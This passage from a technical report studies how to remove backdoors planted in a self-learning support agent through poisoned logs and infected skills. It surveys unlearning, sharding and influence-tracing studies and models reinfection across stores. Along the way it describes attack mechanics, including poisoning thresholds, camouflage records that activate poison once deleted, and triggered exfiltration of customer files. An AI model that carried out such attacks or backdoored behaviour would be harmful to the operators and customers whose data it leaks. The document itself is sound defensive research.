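The clean model $M_2$ produced month 3's logs, although the agent had an infected skill in its prompt. The infected models $M_3$ to $M_8$ produced the logs for months 4 to 9. If one of these infected models uploaded a customer's diagnostic file because of its weights, the log records the upload even if the company had already deleted the skill and blocked the web page. A lineage search that starts from the web page would miss this log unless the company had recorded which checkpoint produced it.

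Logs without an upload are less suspect, but they could still pass on unwanted behaviour through subliminal learning. However, Dang and colleagues did not see this happen with a triggered backdoor.

Exact unlearning doesn't solve this problem by itself, because its guarantee covers only the forget set. If that set contains just the poisoned logs from month 3, the result is equivalent to a model trained on all the other logs, including those written by infected models. To recover the model it would have had without the attack, the company would have to include everything that $M_3$ to $M_8$ wrote in the forget set. Even then, it wouldn't have the logs that an uninfected agent would have written in their place.

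The company could discard months 4 to 9 and lose half a year of learning. It could instead keep the customers' questions and have a clean model answer them again in a sandbox, where it can't send files or repeat real actions. This works best for the first message of each conversation, because the customer's later messages respond to the old model's answers. Removing only the logs with a known upload and replaying the others is the easiest option, but it is the most likely to bring the backdoor back.

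### Sharded training

Full retraining is slow, and Bourtoule and colleagues wanted to make exact removal cheap enough for companies that receive many requests to delete personal data. Their method, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, Aggregated), limits how much of the system any one record can affect:

1. Divide the training data at random into separate groups, called shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without sharing anything between the models.
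3. Divide each shard into slices. Train on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, saving the weights before adding each new slice.
4. To answer a question, ask all the models and combine their answers, for instance by majority vote.
5. To remove a record, go back to the weights saved before its slice and retrain only that shard's model from there.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, removing one record could be up to 510 times faster than full retraining, but only if the record is in the last slice of its shard. Bourtoule and colleagues report much smaller speedups for removing several records: 4.63 times for 8 records in a dataset of purchases, 2.45 times for 18 in a set of house-number images, and 1.36 times for 39 in ImageNet, a large image collection.

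The gains shrink because more records affect more shards. If $k$ records are placed at random in $S$ shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$S\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^k\right]$$

| Records to remove | Shards to retrain, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 60 | 19.1 |
| 200 | practically all |

This agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues, who observed that sharding saves time only while the number of requests is less than three times the number of shards. Slicing still helps beyond that point. A poisoning attack that needs 100 or more logs to work would therefore remove most of the benefit.

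Bourtoule and colleagues also tested assigning records to shards by how likely users were to request their deletion, which reduced retraining more than random placement did. A company worried about poisoning could group logs by the website the agent had read or the customer who supplied the content. An attack through one web page would then affect one or two shards, unless infected skills had spread the payload to logs from other sources.

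Accuracy also falls, because each model learns from less data. On ImageNet, the share of images whose correct label was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop to about 2 points. Language-model fine-tuning also starts from a trained model, so it may lose less accuracy than training from scratch.

The language-model versions train adapters instead of whole models. *Unified Parameter-Efficient Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes exact methods that divide the fine-tuning data into shards and retrain only the adapters that used the deleted records. Adapters need less storage and training compute than full models, but their answers are still awkward to combine. A majority vote works for labels such as "cat" and "dog", but 20 versions of a support agent will seldom write the same message or make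 the same tool call. Running all of them also takes far more compute than running one.

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) trains a separate adapter for each slice in order, so each adapter depends only on its own slice and the earlier ones. If the printer company had used one slice per month, it could switch off the adapters from month 3 onward and immediately have a model based on months 1 and 2. The method also trains several copies with the slices in different orders, and a copy trained on month 3 last would lose only that month. But the printer company's copy would still have been trained on logs that infected models had written.

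SISA's guarantee also assumes that people choose which records to delete without looking at the trained models. An operator cleaning up an infection breaks this assumption by requesting deletions because of what the model did. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) restores the guarantee by choosing the shards independently of one another, so a record can appear in more than one. For a cleanup, breaking the assumption is probably a minor problem compared with failing to find some of the poison.

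### Poison that nobody has identified

Bourtoule and colleagues left poisoning out of their study because they considered their guarantee far stricter than repairing a poisoned model requires. This is true if the operator knows every poisoned record. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when the operator knows only some of them.

In one experiment, researchers put a small white patch on 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and gave all 500 the same wrong label. The trained model then misclassified new images with the patch. The researchers gave several unlearning methods a random 10% to 100% of the poisoned images and measured accuracy on images with the patch.

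Retraining from scratch without the known poisoned images made no difference until about 80% of the poisoned images had been identified. Even 100 remaining poisoned images, 0.2% of the data, could teach the new model the same backdoor. Goel and colleagues saw similar results when 0.2% of the training data was poisoned initially.

When Goel and colleagues tested ordinary mislabelling by swapping the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, accuracy after retraining improved steadily as they identified more of the errors. With a backdoor, however, an operator could remove most of the poisoned data, fully retrain the model and see no benefit.

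Suppose 200 of the printer company's 4,000 logs are poisoned, and the company finds and deletes 100 of them. The 100 it missed make up 2.6% of the remaining 3,900. In the customer-service experiments, which used a dataset of about this size, 100 poisoned examples were enough for a reliable attack, but 80 were not. Retraining on the remaining logs would therefore probably restore the backdoor almost completely.

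Finding 120 of the 200 might be enough, by the same figures. That is 60%, a less demanding target than in the image experiments, but the required share rises with the size of the attack. If the attack fails once no more than $n^*$ poisoned logs remain, an operator facing $n$ of them has to find at least

$$1-\frac{n^*}{n}$$

of the total. With $n^*=80$, that is 60% of 200 logs, 87% of 600 and 96% of 2,000. A skill that adds 20 poisoned logs a day would produce 600 in a month. This calculation assumes that the number of poisoned logs matters more than their share, and that the threshold from one set of experiments applies to another company's agent. An operator should aim to find all of them.

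Goel and colleagues point out that the known poison might help an operator find the rest. This should be easy if the attacker always used the same address, but theoretical results suggest it may be impossible when the known examples are few and the manipulation is subtle. Some approximate methods don't require finding the rest. In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) corrected an image model after identifying only 10 of 100 poisoned images, although in their tests on language models they removed facts about invented authors, not poison.

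### Tracing a bad output to its training data

An operator often discovers an infection from the model's behavior, such as an unexplained upload, before finding any poisoned log. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for tracing one bad output back to the training examples that caused it.

Their starting point is the influence function, which estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. With the sign chosen so that a high score marks a likely cause, the score of a training example $z$ is

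$$I(z)=\nabla L(z_{\text{bad}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L(z_{\text{bad}})$ and $\nabla L(z)$ are the gradients of the loss on the bad output and on the training example, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. The score is high when training on $z$ would make the bad output more likely. On their own, these scores often miss poisoned images and flag many clean ones.

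Δ-Influence blurs, rotates or recolours the misclassified image, pairs it with a random label, and measures how every training example's score changes. The scores of poisoned examples tend to fall each time, because the changes break the link between the attacker's pattern and the wrong label. The scores of clean examples show no consistent change. The method flags examples whose scores fall sharply under nearly all the alterations, and the operator retrains the model without them.

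Li and colleagues tested three attacks on each of two image datasets. Retraining reduced attack success to below 5% in all six cases, while the best alternatives did so in three. Between 2.1% and 37.3% of the flagged images were poisoned. In one case, the method found all 125 poisoned images but flagged about 4,300 in total, roughly 9% of the training data. Test accuracy barely fell, so discarding thousands of clean images did little harm there. The printer company has only 4,000 logs, so discarding clean ones would do harm much sooner. Using more bad outputs can reduce false alarms. In a test on a third dataset, the share of flagged images that were poisoned rose from 49.0% with one bad output to 66.7% with five.

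In these experiments, the share of poisoned images that an operator had to remove also depended on the attack and on which images were removed. In one attack on CIFAR-10, removing the 19.4% of poisoned images that the method found stopped the attack completely, while removing only the other 80.6% left it working every time. Stopping a different attack required removing nearly all the poisoned images.

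The starting point also matters. When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead of a misclassified one, the method failed on CIFAR-10 but still worked on CIFAR-100. The printer company would therefore do better to start from an actual upload than from Monday's log.

Applying this to an agent would require changes, because an operator can't rotate a customer's message, and an agent outputs a sequence of words and tool calls, not a single label. Rephrasing the message and substituting a different action might have a similar effect, but Li and colleagues tested only image classifiers. *RapidUn* (2025) calculates influence scores for language models and uses them to weight each example during unlearning. It starts from a forget set that the operator has already chosen, so it doesn't test whether influence scores can find unknown poison. For now, an operator could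 use such scores to choose which logs to read first, but shouldn't rely on them to compile the forget set.

### Attacks that exploit deletion

Exact unlearning can activate an attack. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who adds poisoned records to the training data, along with camouflage records that cancel their effect. The trained model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the camouflage, as privacy law may allow. When the developer retrains without it, the poison takes effect and the model misclassifies an image the attacker has chosen. The attacker can time the request, for example to let a damaging picture past a platform's filter just before an election.

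Di and colleagues tested the attack by retraining the model from scratch, so a more exact deletion method would not have stopped it. On CIFAR-10, each of the two sets was as large as 0.6% of the clean data. When the poison worked, the camouflage hid it at least 70% of the time in four types of neural network and about 30% of the time in two others. Overall accuracy changed very little, so checking it would not have revealed the attack to the developer.

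The experiments covered only image models and classifiers, and the attacker needed detailed knowledge of the model to design the records. The risk could still affect an agent that trains on customers' conversations. An operator might even delete the camouflage records without being asked, because they looked suspicious during a cleanup. One precaution is to remove all of a contributor's records when any are suspect, though an attacker could supply the poison and the camouflage from separate accounts.

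A second attack makes deletion slow. It targets certified removal, a relaxed form of exact unlearning that adjusts the weights directly and limits how far the result can differ from retraining. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, use a definition in which, for every set of possible models $T$ and every record $z$,

$$P\big(U(A(D),D,z)\in T\big)\le e^{\epsilon}\,P\big(A(D\setminus z)\in T\big)+\delta$$

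and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Small values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ make the two results hard to tell apart, and setting both to zero gives exact unlearning. The system tracks the error that its quick adjustments may have accumulated. When the possible error becomes too large, it retrains from scratch.

In this attack, users contribute slightly altered records and then ask the system to delete them, which could cause a large error. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the system normally handled 132 deletions between full retrainings, but only about 8 when the deleted records were poisoned. Across four datasets, the number of deletions between retrainings fell by 67% to 94%, while the model's accuracy hardly changed. If full retraining takes a thousand times as long as a quick adjustment, as earlier work on this method found, the average deletion on the digits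 dataset took about 13 times as long under attack.

Marchant and colleagues attacked linear models, which are far simpler than language models, and certified removal for deep neural networks was still unsolved when they wrote. Sharded training is vulnerable to a simpler version of the attack, because an attacker who requests the deletion of 60 randomly placed records would make the company retrain about 19 of its 20 shards. The company could save work by handling requests in batches, but if some of them concern records that really are poisoned, the poisoned model would stay in use until the batch is processed.

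## Machine unlearning as an alternative to retraining

Retraining requires old checkpoints, complete logs and a lot of computing time, and a company may lack all three. Approximate unlearning instead starts from the infected model and changes its weights to imitate what retraining would have produced. It is only worth doing if it needs far fewer resources than retraining. Unlike exact methods, it offers no guarantee, so a company can only find out whether it worked by testing the resulting model.

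### Three ways to change the weights

Ordinary training lowers the model's loss on each example. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set, so the model becomes less likely to reproduce the poisoned answers. Used alone, it can ruin the model, because nothing stops the loss from rising. Most versions therefore also keep the loss low on the retained data. One of them, NegGrad+, minimises

$$\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{R}(\theta)-(1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{F}(\theta)$$

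where $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the average loss on the retained data, $\mathcal{L}_F$ is the average loss on the forget set, and $\beta$ sets the balance. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, used $\beta=0.999$, which gives the forget set very little weight.

Gradient ascent tells the model what not to answer, but not what to answer instead. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, show how this can redirect a backdoor without removing it. Let $z_k$ be the model's score for answer $k$ and $p_k$ the resulting probability. If $y^*$ is the attacker's answer, a small step of gradient ascent pushes the scores by

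$$\Delta z_{y^*}\propto -(1-p_{y^*}),\qquad \Delta z_k\propto p_k \ \text{ for every other answer}$$

Gradient ascent gives the biggest score increase to whichever alternative was already the most likely. Suppose the printer company's agent, on seeing the error code, uploads the file with probability 0.90, emails it to a stranger with probability 0.08, and gives the correct advice with probability 0.02. Gradient ascent would then raise the score for emailing four times as fast as the score for the correct advice. Chapagain and colleagues call this trigger shifting, and a test that counts only uploads would miss it.

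Distillation avoids this problem by giving the model a better answer to copy. A student model learns to match the output probabilities of a cleaner teacher:

$$\min_\theta\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. The printer company could use its last clean checkpoint as the teacher on suspicious inputs, though the student would also copy the older model's mistakes. Many operators have no clean model, so *DUP* (Hu, Ding et al., 2025) uses the infected model as a negative example. It trains the student to move away from the infected model's answers on poisoned inputs while learning the correct answers on clean ones.

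The third approach subtracts a direction from the weights. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, begin by making the backdoor stronger. They fine-tune the infected model, with weights $\theta_b$, on a small set of examples that all contain the trigger and the attacker's answer. This gives new weights $\theta_{b+t}$. The difference between the two estimates the direction in which the backdoor lies, and the repaired model is

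$$\hat\theta=\theta_b-\alpha\,(\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b)$$

A small validation set determines $\alpha$, the size of the correction. The method, called TBAR, works only if moving in this direction changes the backdoor and little else. An operator who tried TBAR on an agent would have to keep the intermediate model away from real tools, because that model would be more dangerous than the original.

The approaches differ in what the operator has to supply:

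| Approach | What the operator needs |
|---|---|
| Raise the loss on the forget set | The poisoned examples, and clean data to protect other behaviour |
| Copy a cleaner model | A clean model, and inputs that cause the bad behaviour |
| Subtract a direction | Examples that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour, which need not be the original poison |
| Make the model ignore the trigger | The trigger or a good estimate of it, and clean data |

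An operator who knows only the bad behaviour has to find inputs that cause it. For an agent this may be feasible, because the log of an unauthorised upload contains the trigger, even if nobody can tell which part of the log it is.

### Eight methods with every poisoned example supplied

Pawelczyk and colleagues (ICLR 2025, revised January 2026) gave eight unlearning methods a complete and correct list of the poisoned examples, which a real operator would rarely have. Four of the methods use only the retained data. One continues ordinary training, and another does the same but adds random noise to each step. The third continues training only the network's last layers, and the fourth retrains only those layers from scratch.

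The remaining four methods, gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SSD, use the forget set. SCRUB trains a student model to stay close to the infected model on retained data and to move away from it on the forget set. SSD shrinks the weights that are unusually important for the forget set.

The models were ResNet-18, trained for 100 passes through CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned for 10 passes on 25,000 film reviews. Unlearning could use up to 10% of the original compute, or 10 passes for the image model and one for the language model. Pawelczyk and colleagues consider this generous because a tenth of the cost of training a large model is still a lot of money.

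The results varied greatly among the four kinds of poison. Indiscriminate poison lowers accuracy on everything. With 2.5% of the images poisoned, the model classified 69.62% of test images correctly. Continued training on the clean images raised this to 86.69%, compared with 89.24% for retraining, so it recovered 87% of the lost accuracy. SCRUB reached 84.15%, recovering about three quarters of the loss, although the paper's text describes it as failing completely against this attack. Both last-layer methods lowered the poisoned model's accuracy further, and gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced it to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

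Targeted poison was harder to remove. In this attack, subtle changes to 750 training images cause the model to misclassify one particular picture, without a trigger. Further training on clean data kept the model accurate but did little or nothing to weaken the attack. Gradient ascent removed some of the effect but lowered accuracy by well over 10 percentage points. The attack had worked on only about 30% of the chosen pictures, so the researchers could test removal only on those.

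The GPT-2 backdoor was triggered by the word "Disney" and planted by mislabeling the 355 training reviews that contained it. None of the unlearning methods tested on this backdoor removed it. Only 58 test reviews contained the word, so the test could have missed small improvements, but not a complete removal.

### The Gaussian-noise test

The fourth kind of poison does no damage. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed it to measure whether any influence of the forget set remains. They add random noise $\xi$, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation $\epsilon$, to some of the training images and keep a record of the noise. After unlearning, they take the original image without the noise and calculate $g$, the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the image's pixels. The test statistic is

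$$I=\frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

If the model never trained on the noise, $g$ and $\xi$ are independent, and $I$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the noise shifts the mean.

In one example with 750 poisoned images, the mean had shifted by 0.346 before unlearning and by 0.234 after noisy clean training, so about two thirds of the trace remained. The average of 750 values has a standard error of about 0.037, so even the smaller shift is more than six standard errors from zero, though it reveals little about any single image. The test needs only one trained model, whereas the more accurate of the earlier tests require hundreds.

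The table shows how often a poisoned image was detected, with the test's threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the comparison cases. After perfect unlearning, it would therefore also flag 1% of the poisoned images.

| Method, with 1.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned | Poisoned images recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 2.8% | – |
| Continued clean training | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| Continued training of the last layers | 2.7% | 90.2% |
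| Last layers retrained from scratch | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| Clean training with added noise | 1.5% | 87.3% |
| Retraining | 1% expected | 89.9% |

Noisy clean training came closest, but it transferred badly to language. With 2.5% of the reviews poisoned, GPT-2 was 81.4% accurate after noisy clean training, compared with 88.5% after retraining.

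A more common test checks whether the model's loss on the deleted examples is suspiciously low. Most of the eight methods appeared to work by that test, so a company's model could pass a standard check even though the deleted data still influences it.

### Two explanations for the failures

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move the weights much further than ordinary examples do, so a method with a small budget can't move them all the way back. To test this, they trained linear classifiers on features from ResNet-18. Removing poisoned examples changed the trained weights much more than removing the same number of randomly chosen clean ones.

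Their other explanation is that poison moves the weights in a direction that clean data doesn't affect. Linear regression shows how this can happen. The model predicts $w\cdot x$ for an input $x$, and the gradient of its squared error on clean data is proportional to

$$\sum_i (w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

This is a weighted sum of the clean inputs, so clean training can move $w$ only in directions that those inputs span. It does not undo changes the poison made in other directions. In the experiment, nearly all the variation in the clean inputs lay in 50 of 1,000 dimensions, and the clean training steps were almost at right angles to the change needed to remove the poison. This is the zero inner product case in the gradient account that Zhan and colleagues gave for coding agents.

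Neither explanation has been tested on a full neural network. The regression experiment behind the second explanation used indiscriminate poison, the one kind that clean training largely repaired in ResNet-18. The second explanation also can't account for the failure of gradient ascent and SCRUB, because both methods use the poisoned examples.

### Subtracting the backdoor from image models

Abdelraheem and colleagues had much better results with CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They fine-tuned a CLIP model on each of three image datasets, with 3% of the training data poisoned. The triggers were a small patch, noise blended over the whole image, and a subtle warping. TBAR reduced attack success from between 91% and almost 100% to at most 2%. The operator needed 2,000 images with the known trigger.

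The models kept 96% of their accuracy on average, but this understates the loss because CLIP could already classify many of these images before the fine-tuning. A fairer measure is how much of the improvement survived. On ImageNet with the patch trigger, fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 59.58% to 67.23%, and TBAR lowered it to 63.85%, which erased 44% of the gain. Across all nine combinations of dataset and trigger, TBAR erased between 4% and 44% of the gain. An operator who can discard the fine-tuning, for instance by switching off an adapter, should compare the repaired model with the original one.

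TBAR also worked when the poison came from 500,000 captioned images. With 1,500 triggered examples, it cut the success rate of BadCLIP, an attack designed to resist cleaning, from 99.97% to 0.14% on the larger of two CLIP models. CleanCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes on 100,000 clean examples, left the rate at 73.63%.

If the trigger is unknown, the operator can try to reconstruct it. Abdelraheem and colleagues used DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model treat every image alike. With the reconstructed patterns, TBAR reduced the success rates of three attacks on the smaller model to below 1%, but left the patch attack at 15.28% on the larger model. This method doesn't work against BadCLIP because DECREE can't detect it.

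### Two methods for language models

DUP first detects poisoned inputs by looking for texts whose internal representations are far from those of clean texts or change unusually from one layer to the next. The operator needs a small set of clean examples, but not the original training data or the trigger.

Hu and colleagues tested DUP on four language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen with about 3 billion parameters, after poisoning 20% of the training data. The triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence, a biblical writing style and an unusual sentence structure. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, DUP reduced attack success from 82–100% to at most 5.81%. Accuracy usually fell by a few percentage points, but for Qwen with the fixed-sentence trigger it dropped from 95.66% to 83.53%.

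In six of the eight cases with Llama or Qwen, attack success fell below 0.5%, sometimes to 0.00%, which may be suspiciously low. The attack made negative reviews look positive, and even a clean classifier with about 95% accuracy would call some negative reviews positive by mistake. A rate near zero suggests that the trigger now pushes the model towards "negative", which would be trigger shifting. DUP's objective could easily cause this, because with only two possible answers, moving away from one means moving towards the other. Hu and colleagues measured accuracy on clean reviews and attack success, neither of which would reveal trigger shifting.

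Chapagain and colleagues designed their method, TICU, to prevent trigger shifting. It takes a clean text, adds the trigger, and trains the model to give the same answer to both versions. If $p$ and $q$ are the output probabilities without and with the trigger, the main addition to the ordinary training loss is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Two smaller terms keep the model's internal representations of the two texts similar and its weights close to their starting values. If $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is at most 0.02, adding the trigger can't change the probability of any answer by more than 10 percentage points. This limit applies only to the triggers used in training, so the real trigger may still work if the operator has estimated it badly.

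The evaluation of TICU covers five models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger. It compares the repaired models with retrained ones and does not report attack rates before the repair. The main measure is the gap in accuracy between the repaired and retrained models on texts with the trigger. TICU had a smaller gap than the best competing method in 30 of 45 cases, but it also made the model choose the attacker's answer less often in only 17 or 18 cases, depending on whether one implausible value in the results is a misprint.

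Some of the errors that remain after unlearning aren't due to the backdoor. One attack rewrites the whole text in an odd sentence structure, which confuses clean models too. With this trigger, the repaired BERT model still labelled 47.55% of non-target posts from a hate-speech dataset as the attacker wanted, but its accuracy was within 0.12 percentage points of the retrained model's. Unlearning did fail against the same attack on Mistral, where the repaired model classified 46.80% of triggered news articles correctly, compared with 78.50% after retraining.

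| Method | Models | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy lost on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBAR, known trigger | CLIP, fine-tuned on three datasets | 91–100% | 0–2% | 1.1–3.8 points |
| DUP, on SST-2 | BERT, BART, Llama, Qwen | 82–100% | 0–5.8% | Usually under 5 points, but 12.1 in one case |
| TICU | BERT, DistilBERT, Llama, Mistral, Qwen | Not the measure used | Accuracy with the trigger 0.04–31.7 points from retraining | Usually small compared with other unlearning methods |

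### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the forget set contains. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' targeted attack, each poisoned image looks normal and has the right label. Raising the loss on these images teaches the model to get ordinary pictures wrong, and none of them shows the behaviour the operator wants to remove. The examples for TBAR and DUP contain the trigger and the attacker's answer, which gives unlearning a much clearer target. This difference doesn't explain the "Disney" result, because those reviews also had a trigger and wrong labels.

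TICU also used more computation than Pawelczyk and colleagues would have allowed. It ran for 10 passes through the data, whereas their limit would have been half a pass. Planting the backdoor had taken only 5 passes. Because TICU also needs clean labelled data, a company in the situation these experiments tested could probably have retrained the model with less computation. The method makes more sense for a company that has some clean data but can't repeat the original fine-tuning.

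Another explanation, from Abdelraheem and colleagues, is that larger pretrained models keep different behaviours more separate in their weights. In their experiments on the larger CLIP model, even gradient ascent nearly eliminated all four attacks and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, though a few passes too many often caused accuracy to drop sharply. If they are right, we can infer little from the failures on ResNet-18 about today's much larger language models. But nobody has run the same attacks with the same budget on small and large models, so the effect of size remains uncertain.

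The success criteria also differ. TBAR and DUP succeed if the attack stops working. The noise test requires that no influence of the forget set remains, even harmless influence, so a method could stop the attack and still fail the noise test.

### Removing data or removing a behaviour

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have been using one word for two different goals. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes a whole behaviour that those examples represent. Let $D$ be the training data, $A$ the training procedure, $F$ the forget set, and $B$ the set of all training examples that show the behaviour, including any the operator hasn't found. Then

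$$\text{untraining aims for } A(D\setminus F),\qquad \text{unlearning aims for } A(D\setminus B)$$

Untraining the poisoned examples and removing the backdoor are the same if the operator has found every example. If some are missing, retraining without the known ones still untrains those perfectly but may leave the backdoor working, as it did in experiments by Goel and colleagues.

An infected agent mainly needs unlearning in the narrower sense, because its operator wants the uploads to stop, whichever logs caused them. Untraining has the advantage that it can remove effects nobody has noticed. If the agent also learned from the same poisoned logs to approve refunds for a certain customer, removing only the upload behaviour would leave the refund behaviour in place.

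Specifying which behaviour to remove is also hard. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that an incomplete forget set doesn't determine this by itself. Given 100 logs of stolen diagnostic files, an unlearning method might stop the model from uploading to one address, uploading passwords or uploading anything, including legitimate backups. The company would have to include examples of permitted uploads in the retained data.

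The printer case shows another limit of TICU, which assumes that the trigger means nothing. Here the trigger is a real error code. An agent that ignored the code would stop leaking passwords but also stop giving the right repair advice.

DUP's results suggest that a method can remove a behaviour without finding every example of it. With the sentence-structure trigger on BERT, its detector missed 44% of the poisoned texts, but attack success fell from 89.69% to 5.48%.

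*Potion* (2024) is an early method for partly known poison, and it builds on SSD. SSD calculates how important each weight is to the forget set and to the training data as a whole. If $I_{F,i}$ and $I_{D,i}$ are these two values for weight $\theta_i$, SSD makes the change

$$\theta_i\;\to\;\min\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{I_{D,i}}{I_{F,i}},\,1\right)\theta_i\qquad\text{if } I_{F,i}>a\,I_{D,i}$$

and leaves other weights alone. The constant $a$ sets how many weights it changes, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. With $\lambda=1$, a weight that is ten times as important to the poison as to the data overall shrinks to a tenth of its size. Unlike retraining, this involves no further training on the remaining data, so the poison that the operator missed can't teach the model the backdoor again.

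Earlier tests found that SSD could partly remove a simple image backdoor using an incomplete forget set. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that it left traces of their Gaussian noise at every setting they tried, even with a complete forget set. They attribute the difference to their more adversarial attacks. The goals also differ, since shrinking a few important weights may disable a visible trigger without erasing every trace of the data. Neither result shows how SSD would perform on an agent's tool calls.

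### Whether the removed behaviour comes back

TBAR, DUP and TICU were tested on models after unlearning but before months of further training. An agent that learns from its logs every week would soon differ from the model that was tested. Fine-tuning has restored some of the knowledge that unlearning appeared to remove from language models, so a low attack success rate right after unlearning is weak evidence about later checkpoints.

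Unlearning sometimes leaves the backdoor in the model. DUP leaves the infected model's weights unchanged and puts the entire correction in a LoRA adapter. If an engineer later removes the adapter, or trains a new one from the same base model, the backdoor returns at full strength. Merging the adapter into the weights prevents this, but later training may still undo the correction.

TICU changes the weights that produce the behaviour but constrains them to stay close to the infected model's weights. In experiments, removing this constraint raised the rate at which one Qwen model chose the attacker's answer from 9.33% to 40.93%. Staying close to the infected weights could also make the backdoor easier to relearn, but Chapagain and colleagues did not test this.

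New bad logs from an infected skill are a more direct risk, even if the unlearning worked well. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can use unlearning to install a backdoor, so the company needs to check who chose the examples in its forget set.

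## The order of cleanup and tests of whether it worked

If a company repairs its model but leaves an infected skill in use, the skill will cause more uploads, and training on the logs of those uploads can put the backdoor into the next version of the model. If it cleans the skills but keeps the backdoored model, the model may write the payload into new ones. The company therefore needs to clean its stores in an order that keeps those still infected from reinfecting those already cleaned.

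### How the stores reinfect each other

Experiments support most of the links in this circle, but not all of them.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A poisoned log becomes an infected skill | Shown by Ying and colleagues and, on other systems, by Zhang and colleagues |
| An infected skill leads to more infected skills | Shown by Wu and colleagues |
| An infected skill produces poisoned logs | Partly shown. Payloads ran while agents worked in the EvoMal tests, and a harness would normally log this, but nobody trained a model on such logs |
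| Poisoned logs put a backdoor into a model | Shown by Boisvert and colleagues in simulated environments |
| A backdoored model writes infected skills | Inferred |

None of these studies followed one payload through the whole cycle. The last link is the least certain, because it works only if the trigger is present while the model writes the skill. In the printer company's case the trigger would be present, since the log that the model summarises contains the error code. Even then, the model has learned to perform an upload and may not write one into instructions for later use.

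An adversarial instruction can pass from an agent's skills into its weights and back only if the agent both keeps a skill library and is trained on its own logs. Existing products already have one or the other. According to Wu and colleagues, coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands keep skills they have written. Cursor trains its Composer model on user interactions.

### A reproduction number for several stores

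The reproduction number for a skill library covers only one store. For diseases that spread between different groups, epidemiologists use a next-generation matrix. *Mathematical epidemiology* explains that each entry is the number of new infections in group $i$ caused by one infected individual in group $j$. *Complex responses to movement-based disease control*, a study of livestock trading, gives the reproduction number as the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. This is the factor by which the total number of infections grows each round once each group's share of them has stabilized.

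The following numbers are invented. In each round, an infected skill produces an average of 0.7 new infected skills and 0.3 poisoned training records. A poisoned record produces 0.6 infected skills, through the model that trains on it, and 0.5 further records. Each item is active for one round. With skills first and records second, the matrix is

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.6\\ 0.3 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

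and its largest eigenvalue is

$$\lambda=\frac{0.7+0.5+\sqrt{(0.7-0.5)^2+4(0.6)(0.3)}}{2}\approx 1.04$$

Without the links between the stores, both infections would die out, because 0.7 and 0.5 are below one. With the links, they grow by about 4% per round and double in about 20 rounds. If the company cuts 0.3 to 0.1 by keeping most suspicious logs out of training, the eigenvalue falls to about 0.86, and the infection halves roughly every five rounds.

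Reducing the skill-to-record link from 0.3 to anything below 0.25 would make the infection decline, so the company doesn't have to cut the link completely. When the infection in each store would decline by itself, the combined infection grows only if the product of the two cross-links is greater than the product of the amounts by which each store's own reproduction number falls below one. Here the first product is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the second is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

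The matrix also shows why cleaning one store can fail. If the company deletes every infected skill but overlooks ten poisoned records, it has an average of six infected skills and five poisoned records after one round, and about seven skills and four records after two.

These calculations assume that every record has the same small effect. But in the customer-service experiments, the backdoor appeared abruptly between 80 and 100 poisoned examples. A company could go months without reinfection through the model, then have a sudden outbreak once enough poisoned logs had accumulated. The matrix is therefore more useful for deciding which links to cut than for forecasting an infection.

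### The order of work

An operator should clean a store only after stopping or cleaning everything that writes to it. Applied to an agent that learns from its logs, this rule gives five steps:

1. Suspend learning from logs, including both skill creation and fine-tuning. This temporarily sets every entry in the matrix to zero.
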